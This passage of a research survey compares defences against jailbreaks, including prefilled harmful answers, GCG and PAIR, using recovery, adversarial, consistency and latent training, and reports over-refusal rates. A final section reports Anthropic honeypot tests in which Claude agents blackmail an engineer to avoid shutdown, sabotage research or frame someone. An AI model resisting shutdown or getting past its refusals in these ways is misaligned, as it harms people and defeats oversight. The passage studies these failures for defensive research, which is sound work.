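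Qi and colleagues measured this divergence along harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the value at position k compares how the two models would continue a harmful answer that is already k − 1 tokens long. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, AAAI 2026). So safety training does change the models' predictions at later positions, but much less than at the first few.

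Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It leaves a model vulnerable to anything that gets it past the opening refusal, including unusual token-sampling settings. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer for the chat models to continue, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

### Why an opening refusal satisfies the training signal

When people write example refusals for a model to imitate, they don't write answers that start giving instructions and then refuse, so the model never sees how to refuse after it has started to comply. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for this, because the grader scores only answers the model writes itself. If a model starts to comply with one harmful request in 1,000 and always continues, the grader would penalize only about ten of 10,000 training answers.

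Splitting the harm score into more components adds little pressure on the model to learn more than an opening refusal. An answer that opens with a refusal and stops there, which is close to OpenAI's ideal hard refusal, gets the best possible marks for refusal, specificity and severity. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes the longer answers that could get a bad mark for specificity.

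Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why training on complete refusals still mostly changes the start. They use "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text is already going. In imitation training, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, and the tenth word 99% because the first nine have made it obvious, the push on the first word is 95 times as large.

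Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for imitation training and for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, those later predictions are sensitive to training by at most a constant times √(2ε), and with small enough training steps they stay close to the base model's. In measurements on two Llama models, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but apparently only to around 0.5. That corresponds to ε = 0.5, where the limit no longer restricts anything, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

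Bach and colleagues give a different reason. Early tokens are part of the context for every later token, so many terms of the training loss affect how the model handles early tokens, while a late token affects little beyond its own term. This would apply to any text, so on its own it seems to predict that models learn the ends of all documents badly, which they don't. Lyu and colleagues' explanation seems more convincing in that respect. Their explanation also predicts that later positions will change readily if the training text there is surprising enough.

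### Training on answers that begin badly

A refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is very surprising text, and Qi and colleagues used it as their remedy. They took 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it to repeat its original answers y′ to harmless requests x′:

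$$\text{loss} = 0.2\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + 0.8\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y' \mid x')\right]$$

This recovery training raised the per-token divergence at later positions. The divergence alone can't show whether a model has become safer, so they also tested it:

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
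| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two rows are close to the training examples, which went up to 100 tokens. The GCG rows are better evidence of generalization because GCG changes the request and was not used in training. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Further training on harmful examples could still remove the refusals, and Qi and colleagues expect that adaptive attacks may defeat the method. Researchers have since used self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs, to teach this kind of recovery.

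In another experiment, Qi and colleagues limited how much later training could change the probabilities of the first five tokens of an answer. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the limit and 88.9% without it. A developer who lets customers retrain a model can therefore use this limit to protect refusals that still depend on the first few words.

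Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested recovery training on much longer harmful beginnings. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, while the ordinary chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time. That is substantial transfer if training stopped at about 100 tokens, as it did for Llama, but it is far from reliable. Recovery training didn't help Gemma against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. Recovery training also increased over-refusal on Llama 2, though not on Gemma in the XSTest results.

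Bach and colleagues' remedy targets what they call base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Most are punctuation and formatting. They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished safety training. This is questionable, because any two models that differ must each favour some tokens. Still, training that penalized the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful answers, while imitating an exaggerated version of the chat model, worked well on most models. When answers began with harmful text, failures fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The main results cover general ability but not over-refusal.

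### A wider weakness than the opening

If models tend to continue whatever they have started, an answer can also go wrong after its opening. Lyu and colleagues tested answers that begin as proper refusals and turn harmful partway through. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B usually continued the harmful part, even after a long refusal. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that shallow refusals are one instance of a wider weakness, and that making refusals deeper is an incomplete goal.

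Recovery training transferred only partly to this case. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 25 harmful tokens, the results were:

| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 6.5% | 2.7% |

The last row is Lyu and colleagues' own method, a form of adversarial training. For each example, it finds which of 32 positions in a refusal would make harmful text hardest for the current model to recover from, then trains the model to refuse from there. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results when the harmful text came partway through. But when it came at the start, the new method did worse on Gemma than ordinary recovery training, with failure rates of 14% to 29% instead of 7% to 23%. Image classifiers showed the same kind of trade-off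 between the attack used in training and other attacks.

These tests assume that someone can put words into the model's answer. Chat users usually can't, but anyone running an open model can. The tests also matter for ordinary jailbreaks, because many of them work by making a compliant opening more likely. Lyu and colleagues' method cut the GCG attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, although its training examples didn't alter the requests.

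### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang and colleagues found that models often still detect that an answer is harmful while they are writing it. Chat software places a few special markers between the user's message and the model's answer, and during refusal training the model repeatedly learns to refuse or answer just after these markers. When Zhang and colleagues reinserted the markers partway through a harmful answer, the model often stopped and refused.

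Any-Depth Alignment uses this as a defence in two ways. One version pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, inserts the markers in a temporary copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If that text contains a refusal, the real answer stops. Without this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500.

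The other version judges whether the answer is harmful without having the model write anything. It applies a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted values from inside the network, to the model's internal state at the markers. On the 500-token test where recovery training reached 47% to 61%, the first version reached 79% to 94% and the probe reached at least 99.7%. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of conversations on XSTest, although that figure leaves out harmless requests that the model refuses. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

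The probe kept working after changes that undid recovery training. Training the recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps. So a model can stop refusing but still have the information it would need to refuse.

The defence has to run on the developer's servers, since anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off. A few harmful tokens may also reach the user before it acts. The attacks in the tests appear to have targeted the models and not the probe, so they are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an adversary who knows about the probe.

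### Where refusal sits inside the network

Depth in the answer is different from depth in the network, which passes each token through a stack of layers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied how the training objective affects where in this stack refusal arises. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: imitating answers, imitating answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers with a method called ORPO. Each cell shows the success rate of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, then the share of harmless XSTest requests refused:

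| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Training on preference pairs gave the best protection against jailbreaks on all three models, but the resulting models refused about a third of the harmless requests. The training objective may not explain the whole difference, because the preference runs also used a different set of prompts.

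Nguyen and colleagues located refusal by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In Llama and Qwen, this difference peaked partway through the network after plain imitation or preference training, but built up gradually over the layers after training with reasoning. They also swapped the activity of individual parts of the network between prompts to see which parts affected refusal. In Llama, a single attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect after plain imitation, while preference training spread the effect over several parts.

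Spreading refusal over many parts of a model doesn't always make it robust. Both plain imitation and preference training spread refusal widely in Gemma, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time against one and 3.4% against the other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tried achieved all three of their goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few parts, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

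### Models that reason before answering

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning models seldom recover from a bad start, although writing out their thoughts before answering should give them time to do so. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The first word itself had almost no predictive value. This differs from Qi and colleagues' finding because the early decision shows up in the model's internal state, not in its opening words.

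Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off partway and sampled eight final answers from each cut. The value 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those answers that refuse, measures how uncertain the outcome still is. It would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. After 20% of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2 for every model, which is roughly the value when one outcome has a 95% chance. About 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the text came when the value was already that low.

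An early decision can be good, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. But turning reasoning on didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The existing defences that Ri and colleagues tried mostly increased over-refusal.

In some reasoning models, the start of the reasoning is a weak point, much like the start of an answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The internal signal for refusal dropped sharply at the first token the models wrote, which was usually part of an opening like "Okay" or "Alright". Making the 8-billion-parameter model start with one safety-related word cut its harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5%.

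Yang and colleagues then trained a single artificial token for that position and left the rest of the model unchanged. The token lowered the rate to 2.2%, but placing it before the user's request didn't help. Over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6%, and GCG attacks still succeeded 25.3% of the time. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) puts the drop later, just before the final answer. The weak point may well differ between models.

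*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately places the decision to refuse at the start of the response. Its models first assess what the user wants, then write "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then reply. In one version, the reinforcement learning reward checks only that the label is correct for the conversation and that a reply follows. This is about as coarse as a training signal can be, but it acts at the point where the model commits to complying or refusing. Averaged over five tests of conversations that lead up to a harmful request, the share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B.

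Ma and colleagues tested a related version that used a language model as the grader. Removing the decision line while leaving the assessment in place reduced safety more than any other change they tried. The per-token divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the whole assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen. The Llama model still gave unsafe answers 41.5% of the time in conversations written by human attackers. All the attacks were fixed scripts, so none of the tests covered an attacker who aimed at the decision line.

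## Adversarial training of refusals in language models

Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks by using jailbreaks as training data. They attack the model, keep the disguised requests that it answered, train it to refuse those, and then attack the new version. The aim has the same min-max form as in adversarial training for images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\tilde x \in A(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)}\, h(x, y)\right]$$

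Here x is a harmful request, A(x) contains every disguised version of it, and h is 1 if the answer y helps with the original request and 0 otherwise. The maximum is now over disguises instead of small changes to a picture, and θ is again the model's parameters.

Nobody can list every way to disguise a harmful request, so developers train on the disguises that a few known attacks produce. A model can then lower its loss by learning what those attacks look like, much as image classifiers often resisted only the kind of change they had trained on. The model would score well on a test with more jailbreaks of the same kind whether it had learned to recognize harmful requests or only those attacks.

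The result also depends on how the tester gets the jailbreaks. Stored jailbreaks don't change in response to the defence. In PAIR, a common attack, a second language model rewrites a request after each refusal, so running PAIR afresh on the defended model is a harder test than reusing old PAIR prompts. Training an attacker against the defended model is an even harder test and comes closest to simulating an adaptive adversary.

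### Attacks found by reinforcement learning

*CHASE* compares two defenders that differ only in the attacks they trained on. The main defender's attacks came from a model trained to rewrite harmful requests without having seen any examples of jailbreaks. This attacker's reward was the StrongREJECT score of Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the rewrite, multiplied by a rating of how well the answer met the original request, so rewrites that made the request harmless received little reward. The defender, also Llama-3.1-8B, trained on about 800 successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests. The comparison defender was trained the same way, but with stored PAIR jailbreaks in place of the rewrites.

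The table gives StrongREJECT scores under five attacks, averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests:

| Attack | Untrained | Trained on PAIR | Trained on the attacker's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP (branching search over rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

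The PAIR-trained defender's harm score fell by 79% on PAIR but by only 9% on the other four attacks together, so testing on PAIR alone would have overstated its robustness. On those same four attacks, the score of the defender trained on rewrites fell by 51%. The choice of training attacks therefore made a large difference, at least for this one model. The grader, StrongREJECT, was not independent, because it also helped to select the training data.

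On one of the two sets, training lowered the main defender's harm score under PAIR from 0.71 to 0.57, but its refusal rate stayed at 11%. The score fell because its answers were less convincing and specific. This may partly reflect lost ability, since its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, dropped from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. Under AutoDAN, refusals on the same set rose from 38% to 79%, so the defender did learn to refuse under that attack.

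*CHASE* attributes the weak result on PAIR to the way PAIR adapts to refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because TAP also revises its prompts in response to the target, and the defender halved TAP's score. But adaptation clearly matters, because stored PAIR jailbreaks, which can't adapt, never succeeded against this defender according to JailbreakBench's grader.

The researchers then ran two more rounds, each time training the attacker further against the latest defender. The average score under the five attacks fell from 0.48 before training to 0.27, then 0.16 and 0.12. The attacker itself, however, avoided a refusal in 51% of its attempts against the untrained model and in 76% by the third round. Its harm score still fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Since refusals had become rarer, the drop came from the answers being much vaguer. Either the defender had learned to comply without revealing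 much, or the attacker's rewrites had lost much of their harmful content.

### Training on plain requests alone

Variety in the training attacks may matter less than *CHASE* suggests. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small controller that scales the outputs of 20% of the attention heads. Each head's output is multiplied by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the prompt. Training selects the heads and learns the factors together. It used only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and the target responses to the harmful ones were refusals in the model's usual style.

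The defence was tested on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. When the 15 harmful training prompts were split equally between plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, the models rejected 96.6% of the test prompts on average. When all 15 were plain requests, they rejected 96.4%. With this plain training, the models refused 10.3% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8.6% without the defence. The plain training included no jailbreaks, so it can't have taught the models to recognize particular attacks.

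The test was fairly easy, though. Without any defence, the five models already rejected 43% to 87% of the prompts, and 71% on average. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B rejected 71% of the PAIR prompts, whereas in *CHASE* the same model refused only about 10% of requests under PAIR. The two papers' judging methods differ, but the gap is so large that the PAIR attack in *CHASE* was probably much stronger.

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, which had again been trained on plain requests. The models rejected an average of 85.2% of these attacks, compared with 94.7% of GCG and PAIR prompts prepared beforehand. Adapting the attacks therefore nearly tripled the failure rate. The undefended models rejected only 59% under these attacks, so the training kept much of its benefit.

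The way a defence changes the model may matter as much as the list of attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 prompts achieved almost the same average rejection rate, 96.1%, but the resulting models gave helpful answers to only 25% of everyday harmless requests. The controller may not have learned to refuse everything because it has only about 10,000 parameters and can do little except strengthen or weaken existing behaviour.

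### Consistency training

Most models already refuse the plain version of a harmful request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses those refusals as training targets. The model responds to the plain request and is then trained to give the same response to a disguised version. Developers don't have to write refusals, and if they change the refusal policy, the model's fresh responses reflect the new one. The method can only spread behaviour the model already has, so Irpan and colleagues kept only the 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one.

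On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. Four smaller Gemma models also improved, but less evenly, with final success rates on the first benchmark ranging from 2% to 34%. All the jailbreaks were fixed in advance. They mixed types the models had trained on with new ones, so the results don't show how much of the improvement carried over to new types.

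Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model learn from its own mistakes instead of from fixed answers. At each training step, the model answers the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores every token of that answer. The penalty on token t is

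$$\delta_t = \log P_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}) - \log P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives a compliant word a probability of 60% and the frozen copy gives it 1%, the penalty is ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. The correction can therefore reach the middle of a harmful answer. The work on early-token refusals showed that training on complete refusals seldom does this.

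Han and colleagues trained three models both ways, on 100 harmful requests with PAIR-style jailbreaks. They tested them on other requests with stored jailbreaks, and then with an attacker that they trained separately against each defended model. The success rates of the attacks were:

| Model | Fixed answers: stored jailbreaks | Fixed answers: trained attacker | On-policy: stored jailbreaks | On-policy: trained attacker |
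|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The two methods look equally good when tested with stored jailbreaks. The weakness of the two Qwen models trained on fixed answers showed up only against the trained attacker, which succeeded on at least 94% of requests against the undefended models.

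The on-policy results are the strongest in this section against an adaptive attacker, but they have two limits. The attacker learned from PAIR examples, so it adapted only within the one attack style the defenders had trained on. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored at least 0.75 on StrongREJECT, so moderately useful help counted as a successful defence.

The perfect result for gpt-oss-20b with fixed answers is misleading, because the model's accuracy on a mathematics test had fallen from 91% to 7%. On-policy training preserved most of gpt-oss-20b's ability, but it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same test from 81% to 59%, which is too large a drop to call "minimal". The jailbreak results include no over-refusal rates.

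### Learning a sentence instead of learning to refuse

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, combined a similar on-policy signal with a wider range of attacks. They trained on five kinds of jailbreak, generated new attacks against each version of the model, and corrected only the answers that a grader judged harmful. They compared the result with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which also uses a wide range of prompts but trains the model towards a fixed refusal.

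After DAT, Qwen2.5-14B gave one stock reply to almost all undisguised harmful requests. In 100,000 answers to such requests, the original model produced 99,699 different texts, while the DAT version produced 268, one of which accounted for 99.66% of its answers. On XSTest, all the DAT version's flat refusals read "Sorry, I can't do that."

To find out whether refusing in general had become more likely, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how probable each model found the same set of prepared refusals. The figures are average changes in the natural logarithm of the probability per token:

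| Training | The model's own usual refusals | Refusals typical of other models | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | +4.0 | −32.8 | −45.5 |
| Self-distillation | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

DAT made its own refusal sentence more likely and every other way of refusing far less likely. When the researchers made the answer begin with eight tokens of compliance, the DAT model no longer refused directly. It usually broke off or produced repetitive nonsense, and it complied in only a small share of cases. The self-distilled model still refused fairly often.

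They also proved that training on fixed refusals can leave this behaviour undetermined. Two models can have exactly the same training loss, although one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does, because the loss never covers what follows such an opening. For their own method, let r be the probability of eventually refusing after a given opening. If K is the divergence between the trained model's continuations of the disguised request and the frozen copy's continuations of the plain one, then

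$$|r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{copy}}| \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

With K = 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This bound helps only if the frozen copy itself recovers, and the loss used in practice only approximates K. The result about fixed refusals assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently, which isn't true of a real network. It shows that this kind of training doesn't guarantee recovery, though recovery may still occur.

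A model can rely on a stock reply and still resist attacks well. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues added two rounds of self-distillation to the DAT model, at least one attack succeeded for only 1% of requests, the lowest figure in their tests. That model still gave one identical reply 99.89% of the time.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training leaves the text of the request alone. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in whatever direction makes a refusal least likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

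$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ a(x) + \delta,\ \text{refusal})\right]$$

a(x) stands for the activations that request x produces, and δ is the change made to them. Casper and colleagues presented the method in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures. Every jailbreak works through the activations, so training on a region of them might cover attacks that nobody has written yet. It also takes less compute than testing thousands of candidate texts at every training step.

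The limit ε raises the same problem as it did for image classifiers. A jailbreak may change the activations by more than ε, and many changes within the limit may not correspond to any text a user could type. The model might also make its activations larger so that the change has less effect, as Goodfellow and colleagues' networks did.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested a released Llama-3-8B model that had gone through latent adversarial training, alongside other versions of the same model. "New wordings" are prompts that a different kind of language model writes for the same harmful goal:

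| Version | GCG | PAIR | New wordings | At least one attack works | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59% | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11% | 56% | 92% | 96% | 53% |
| DAT | 2% | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42% |
| Self-distillation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44% |

Latent training helped a great deal against GCG, and it cut the success rate of an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt from 100% to 0%. But it did little against prompts with new wording, where a defence against unforeseen attacks should do best. The comparison favours DAT and self-distillation, the last two rows, because both had trained on new wordings for other requests, and self-distillation had also trained on PAIR and GCG. Self-distillation's 8% is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of attack. Even so, PAIR alone succeeded against the latent-trained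 model more than half the time. On this evidence, latent adversarial training is at best a partial defence, though results from a single released model can't establish what the method could achieve.

Irpan and colleagues tried a related method, training the model's activations on a disguised request to match those on the plain one. They had expected this either to be too difficult or to work much better than matching the answers, but neither happened. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the jailbreak success rate on the first benchmark only from 67.8% to 52.2%, whereas matching answers reduced it to 2.9%. However, the model still answered 95% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 73% after matching answers.

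### Over-refusal from surface cues

The jailbreaks in a training set usually differ from the harmless prompts in style as well as in harm. The attacker in *CHASE* had settled on fiction and role-play, while the harmless training prompts were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A model can separate the two groups fairly well just by refusing fiction.

The *CHASE* defender seems to have learned roughly that. It refused none of 100 other Alpaca prompts, but on XSTest it refused 92% of harmless questions set in games or stories, 84% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 76% of those using figurative language. It answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures.

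*CHASE* presents this as a reasonable tradeoff, since most jailbreaks in circulation involve some kind of pretending. But a set of hand-written role-play jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time, so the defender refused most harmless fiction without reliably refusing harmful role-play. The argument also doesn't apply to figurative language, which doesn't involve pretending.

Self-distillation led to similar errors. The Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on harmless prompts containing a word with a second, dangerous meaning. It called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues think this suggests sensitivity to surface cues, but they note refusal rates by category can't show what the model learned.

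The next table compares the share of harmless XSTest prompts that models answered before and after training. The starting figure for *CHASE* comes from Obidov and colleagues, who tested the same untrained model:

| Defence | Harmless prompts in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CHASE*, Llama-3.1-8B | Everyday instructions | 92% | 44% |
| Consistency training with fixed answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 90% | 78% |
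| Self-distillation, Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary conversations | 84% | 31% |
| Self-distillation, Llama-3-8B | Ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that look harmful | 80% | 44% |
| *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, plain requests only, average of five models | Everyday instructions | 91% | 90% |

The self-distilled Llama model answered far fewer XSTest prompts than before, even though half of its harmless training data consisted of prompts that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such prompts would fix over-refusal. Leaving out harmless data makes over-refusal much worse. After one round of self-distillation, a Llama model trained with ordinary conversations answered 76% of the XSTest prompts, and one trained without them answered none.

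## Anthropic's training on its own test scenarios

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared training on data that closely resembles a test with training on data that differs greatly from it, though not for refusals. Its experiments concern AI agents that misbehave in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The user doesn't ask for anything harmful and nobody attempts a jailbreak, so the results apply to refusal training only by analogy. But every developer who finds a fault faces the same choice of whether to train on more cases like the ones that revealed it.

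### Misconduct in staged situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault it had found in its Claude 4 models the year before. The tests for this fault are honeypots, staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model reads an organisation's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model fails the test if it threatens to expose the affair. Another honeypot gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and a third gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime.

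Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's own training had encouraged this behaviour and concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat conversations without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AIs that resist their makers. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

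### Good behaviour with and without reasons

In its first attempt, Anthropic had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the three honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. This training reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

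They then kept the scenarios but changed the answers. While generating new transcripts, they added an instruction to the system prompt, the text in which a developer describes the model's role. The most effective instruction described an AI that opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model trained on the new answers without seeing it. In these answers, the model made the same choices as before but discussed its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

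In the third dataset, which was much less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model has no action to take. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the risks on both sides and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the threshold to people who know the grid. Training on three million tokens of such advice also lowered the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth of the data.

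| Added training data | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |

The fifth row comes from an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one step to see how much it contributes. Claude normally drafted each piece of advice under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and why, then rewrote the draft with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Leaving out a similar rewrite of the users' questions instead raised the rate only to 2%, an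 increase within the margin of error.

The quality of the answers made most of the difference, whether the training data was close to the test or far from it. Training on advice with weaker answers did slightly worse than simply imitating good behaviour in test-like scenarios, so distance from the test doesn't explain why the advice worked so well on it.

Kutasov and colleagues think the best answers worked because they taught the model why some actions are better than others. That seems likely, but rewriting an answer can also change its tone, consistency and advice, and the ablation doesn't separate these effects. They also mention that putting an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals before well-behaved answers during training lowers the model's misbehaviour further, though this instruction has nothing to do with better reasons. Apparently the model learns more from behaving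 well when the prompt encourages it to misbehave.

### How far the advice was from the test

The advice differed from the honeypots more in form than in subject. The process that generated it began with a summary of the fault, which was that a model was willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then listed the principles in the constitution that seemed relevant. Many of the users in the resulting data could get what they wanted by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, which is the same temptation the agent faces in a honeypot. The result shows that training on giving advice transferred to taking action, but it doesn't show that ethical training on an unrelated subject would have worked as well.

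The honeypots weren't a fully held-out test either. Their prompts weren't used in the advice data, but Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets by how well the trained models did on the honeypots. Some of the best-scoring dataset's advantage may therefore be luck, though luck can't explain much of a fall from 22% to 1%.

A better check is an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misconduct. On an older version of Anthropic's audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The 85-million-token model had matched the advice-trained model on the honeypots, so honeypot results alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either.

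### How a test loses its value

After training on Anthropic's first dataset, which left out the reasons, the model still failed 15% of the time, so the fault remained visible. A dataset that brings the failure rate close to zero can be more dangerous. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test may leave most of a problem in place while removing the developer's means of detecting it.

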